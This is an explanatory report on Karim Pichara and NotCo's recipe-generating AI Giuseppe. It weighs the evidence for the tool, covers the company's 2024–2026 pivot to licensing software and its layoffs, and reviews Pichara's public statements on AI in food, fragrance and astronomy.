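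Researchers have run part of such a test on another system. *Artificial Intelligence for Food Innovation* (Datta, Buehler and colleagues, 2025) reviews a program trained on 2,216 burger recipes. Some of its burgers beat a Big Mac for flavour and overall liking in blind restaurant surveys. The review also says NotCo has successfully used AI to replicate animal textures, but the evidence it cites is NotCo's patents. Pichara co-wrote the review, and an earlier version, *AI for Sustainable Food Futures*, lists his address as NotCo. The later version declares no competing interests, which is surprising given that it praises his company. *Artificial Intelligence and the Generative Science of Food Formulation* (Tac and Kuhl, 2026) cites the cabbage and pineapple milk as an example of AI design but does not test how NotCo arrived at it. Ellen Kuhl was also the corresponding author of the 2025 review.

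Journalists have been more cautious about the results. When NotCo won a patent in 2021, The Spoon's *Plant-Based Food Producer NotCo Granted U.S. Patent for Its AI Technology* noted that few if any plant-based producers had managed to mimic meat or dairy completely. MIT's *2023 Climate Tech Companies to Watch* (2023) attributed to the company the claim that Giuseppe's formulas recreate the sensory qualities of animal foods. NotCo's best evidence was its sales. The founders started in Latin America, where there was little vegan culture, so the products had to win over people who could buy the animal version instead. Tech Brew reported that sales had tripled every year for four years, although NotCo would not disclose the amounts. Sales also depend on price, marketing and distribution, so they are indirect evidence about the software at best.

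### From selling food to selling software

In July 2021 NotCo raised $235 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. It then formed a joint venture with Kraft Heinz to make plant-based versions of the American company's products, including its boxed macaroni cheese and Oscar Mayer hot dogs. In 2024 NotCo handed its own consumer business in the United States and Canada to Kraft Heinz.

For Pichara, the more important change was that other food makers began to pay for Giuseppe. He told Green Queen in 2025 that NotCo was working with Mars, Mondelēz and Nestlé. Some clients asked NotCo to develop or improve products, while others used the software in their own laboratories. The work had also expanded from imitating animal products to cutting sugar, reducing costs and replacing scarce ingredients. After cocoa prices surged in 2024, Ferrero, the maker of Nutella, asked NotCo to find substitutes. In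 2025 the company launched Concept Quant, a portal that gives brands direct access to Giuseppe, and by March 2026 clients could run a version in their own cloud systems with their own data, according to FEN, Universidad de Chile.

During 2026 NotCo gave up much of its remaining food business. It passed its Argentine operation to the food company Molinos Río de la Plata. iProUP's *La startup foodtech regional más conocida dejó de vender comida* (2026) dates the transfer to June, but Badal's article in the newspaper La Tercera, *NotCo* (2026), implies July or later. In September NotCo sold its Brazilian business to the investment firm Ferrara, and FoodBev Media's *NotCo sells Brazil operations to Ferrara, reportedly shuts down Mexico business* added that the company had reportedly closed in Mexico. Badal wrote that disappointing finances had forced the change of strategy, and that people familiar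 with NotCo now likened it to an AI consultancy for multinationals.

The cuts included people who had helped to build Giuseppe. Olmos (2026) reported in *NotCo despide a parte de los equipos científico y culinario* that in late July NotCo dismissed 16 employees in Chile and the United States, including some of its scientific and culinary staff. BioBioChile's *Mientras expande su negocio de IA* (2026) added that senior executives were among those who left. With fewer cooks, the software could have fewer scored recipes to learn from, unless clients' data and tasting panels make up the difference.

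On 30 November 2026, NotCo told its staff that it would concentrate on selling licences and the use of its platform, and announced changes to its executive team. Rivera (2026) reported in *NotCo redefine su estrategia para ser una plataforma vertical de IA* that Pichara, the company's co-founder and former chief technology officer, was joining the board of directors.

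## What Pichara has said publicly about AI

In mid-2024, while he was still NotCo's chief technology officer, Pichara returned to UC for what DCC UC called a "fireside chat" with students interested in computer science, start-ups and AI. He talked about the stages the NotCo team had gone through as entrepreneurs, the role of computer science in the world and how it helps in building a business. The department's summary does not quote him or mention any opinion about AI itself.

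Pichara's own words come mostly from the trade and business press outside Chile. Tech Brew interviewed him in August 2021, and the accounting firm EY quoted him the same year in an award profile, *Matías Muchnick and Karim Pichara*. AgFunderNews interviewed him some time after June 2024 for *NotCo CTO*, and Green Queen spoke to him in late February 2025. All four identified him as NotCo's chief technology officer. He was also a guest, as the company's co-founder, on the Food Matters Live podcast episode *Could AI solve our meat alternative challenges?*, whose published description calls him "the father of Giuseppe" but does not quote him.

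The exception is *Análisis de Datos Astronómicos*, a much older article that Pichara co-wrote with Angeloni and Eyheramendy while he was a UC professor. It explains machine learning for astronomy to readers of the computing magazine *Bits de Ciencia*. The article is undated but cites research up to 2011. A biographical note beside it lists him as an assistant professor and describes his Harvard post as a postdoctoral position from 2011 to 2013. This is good evidence that he held a research post there, although 2013 may have been only the planned end date when the magazine came out.

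### What AI can do for science and industry

In the magazine article, Pichara and colleagues argued for AI because of the amount of data new telescopes would produce. They expected the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope to collect about 30 terabytes a day for ten years, twice the nightly figure that Becker and colleagues gave in 2020. Another survey would measure more than ten billion objects in infrared light.

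Pichara's argument about AI in food is based on the number of possible recipes. He told Green Queen that a product developer working from experience might know a few hundred formulations similar to the one needed, and called this "a super biased approach". He said the possible combinations outnumber the grains of sand on Earth. The comparison is reasonable. One NotCo patent lets the software choose from 1,075 ingredients, and there are about 4 × 10¹⁹ ways to pick eight of them, even ignoring quantities. The world's beaches are estimated to hold roughly 10¹⁹ grains of sand.

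But a large number of recipes doesn't by itself justify using AI, because nearly all of them would be inedible and an experienced cook can rule most of them out without trying them. The software has to be better than the cook at finding the few good ones. Pichara's main example is NotMilk. According to AgFunderNews, Giuseppe identified that combining pineapple and cabbage would generate lactones, aroma compounds found in dairy products. The lactones give a chemical reason for the odd pairing, but NotMilk is a single success that the company selected.

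His more persuasive argument is that the parts of a recipe affect one another. He told AgFunderNews that people tend to change one variable, test the result and then change the next, whereas AI can deal with all of them together. He made the same point to Green Queen with the example of sugar, which affects flavour and texture as well as sweetness.

Suppose tasters give a chocolate milk 7 out of 10. With less sugar it scores 5, and with a thickener added it scores 6, but with both changes it scores 8. A developer who tries each change separately and keeps only improvements will reject both and miss the better drink. Food scientists can find it without AI by testing the changes in combination, which takes only four recipes here. But with ten possible changes, there are 1,024 combinations. A program that could accurately predict most of the results would save a lot of cooking.

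Pichara also sees a use for AI before anyone writes a recipe. He described letting a marketing or innovation team decide on the next product as "very limited", and suggested that AI could search social media and the products already on sale to find something people want but cannot buy. He presented this idea to Green Queen as a "what if", but also said that NotCo's platform could already generate product concepts and help people decide which to launch.

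He made his most ambitious statement in the EY profile, which celebrated the company. He said that the founders had set out to change the world by building the first AI to solve "an open problem", which was how to make plant-based food that matches the flavour, colour and texture of meat or milk. He did not say in the profile that they had done so.

Pichara told AgFunderNews that within three years most of NotCo's revenue would come from its technology and its services to other companies. By late 2026 NotCo had disposed of much of its food business, which raises technology's share of revenue even if software sales do not grow. The prediction could therefore come true even if demand for the software is weaker than he expected.

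### How to build it

A common theme of the magazine article and the later interviews is that good data is hard to obtain and a program should make the most of it. A telescope does not record a star's type, so astronomers have to label examples by hand. No labelled examples existed for the new infrared survey, so the group at UC had to build a collection. It planned to do this partly by observing Omega Centauri, a cluster of several million stars, including several hundred variable ones.

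To save telescope time and experts' time, Pichara and his co-authors proposed active learning, as he had for anomalies in 2008. There the program favoured the strangest records. Here it asks about the star whose label would most reduce its uncertainty about the others. The article measures uncertainty by entropy, which in its usual form is

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the probability that the star belongs to class c. A star that the classifier thinks equally likely to be either of two types has an entropy of 1, and one that it places at 90 to 10 has an entropy of 0.47. Imagine 100 stars at 50 to 50, with a total entropy of 100. If a label for star A would move half of them to 90 to 10, the total would fall to about 73. If star B is a one-off, its label might tell the program almost nothing about the rest, so the program asks about A. It cannot know the answer beforehand and has to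 estimate the benefit from its current predictions, which may be poor at the start.

In the researchers' test, the classifier needed only 30 per cent of the training examples to match the precision and recall it achieved with all of them on one class, apparently classical Cepheids. Results were similar for the other classes except RRab stars, for which it needed every example. Pichara and his co-authors reported that some results were unstable, and that they had not yet found an automatic way to tell when the program had learned enough.

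By 2021 Pichara was putting more emphasis on the variety of data. He told Tech Brew that more data had improved Giuseppe by "orders of magnitude", but that extra entries were sometimes not enough and the system needed new variables from new instruments. This makes sense for food, because ten thousand more lists of nutrients will not show how crunchy something is if none of them includes texture measurements.

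The fragrance tool that NotCo had just launched when he spoke to AgFunderNews needed another kind of data. NotCo trained Giuseppe on tens of thousands of formulations from Cramer, a Chilean flavour and fragrance company, so that a user could ask in ordinary words for, say, an ocean scent on a summer's day. Pichara said the team had to connect everyday language with perfumers' jargon, and both with the chemistry of the molecules. The tool produces a formula in seconds, and he said this work had once taken days, weeks or even months. Someone still has to mix the formula and smell it, so the time saving on a finished fragrance is likely to be smaller.

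Pichara is less convincing on bias. He told Green Queen that his inexperience with food had helped when he wrote the first version of Giuseppe, because it left the software "totally unbiased". The software may well have been free of the food industry's habits, but he had trained it on whatever he could find online, and published data presumably covers common foods better than obscure ones. His later research on variable stars showed how badly a classifier can do when its training data favours easy cases.

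### How people should work with it

Pichara's clearest statement on this subject is from 2021, when he told Tech Brew that he and his colleagues had conceived of Giuseppe as "an assistive technology". He said such a system must learn from its mistakes and also "teach something new to the user". He expected the chef to learn too, by cooking combinations the chef would not have thought of, whereas the expert in the astronomy article only supplied labels.

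He has also said that AI will not replace trained flavour and fragrance scientists. He told AgFunderNews that it would make them much faster, so that one senior fragrance expert might handle "10 or 20 projects at the same time instead of three or four". At those rates, some could still lose their jobs. A company with 60 projects would need 15 to 20 experts now but only three to six with AI, and the rest would keep their jobs only if the company took on several times as many projects. That could happen, since cheaper development may attract more clients, but he did not explain why he expected it.

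NotCo dismissed scientific and culinary staff in July 2026, during a change of strategy that Badal attributed to disappointing finances. There is no evidence that software took over their work, so the dismissals do not settle the question.

Pichara told Green Queen that food makers would benefit if their own research teams adopted AI, a technology NotCo wanted to sell them. His published remarks don't cover how schools or universities should teach AI, or whether students should use tools such as ChatGPT. His 2024 talk at UC comes closest, but the department's account of it is about entrepreneurship.

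### Risks and regulation

Pichara's published remarks include nothing on AI safety or AI regulation. When he told Green Queen that "regulations are changing all the time", he meant rules about food. He said governments were pushing manufacturers towards better products, which was good for NotCo because the manufacturers would need help with their recipes. He mentioned changing regulations to AgFunderNews for the same reason.

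His silence about the risks of AI is weak evidence of what he thinks, because the interviewers asked about food and NotCo's business. None of the questions Tech Brew printed was about those risks.

### His presence in the Chilean media

There is little evidence that Pichara comments often on AI in the Chilean media. The talk, four interviews and profiles, podcast and magazine article make seven public appearances over more than a decade. Only the talk and the article were in Chile, and both were for university audiences. La Tercera, El Mercurio and CNN Chile do not seem to have published any comment by him on AI, though a fuller search of Chilean outlets, particularly the broadcaster T13, might find some.

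The Chilean press often turns to Muchnick for comment from NotCo. Badal's article in La Tercera opens with a remark Muchnick made in January 2024. Bortnick's *Matías Muchnick, CEO de NotCo*, in The Clinic, reports on a public discussion in which Muchnick talked about the importance of AI. These are Muchnick's views, which Pichara may or may not share.

The department's mid-2024 news page that covers Pichara's talk also records comments that three of UC's computer scientists made in the press. Denis Parra, discussing the song generator Udio, told El Mercurio that generative AI had advanced more slowly in music than in images. Marcelo Mendoza spoke to CNN Chile about Meta's plan to train AI on Facebook and Instagram users' data, and said that new European rules required large companies to ask for permission. Andrés Neyem discussed a law on internet access, rather than AI, on the television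 channel Chilevisión.

All three commented only once, so none of them is a frequent commentator either. But they were explaining other people's technology or new laws to the public, and the department identified them as academics. Apart from the astronomy article, almost all of Pichara's published comments on AI are about NotCo's products, its clients or the software he built for the company.
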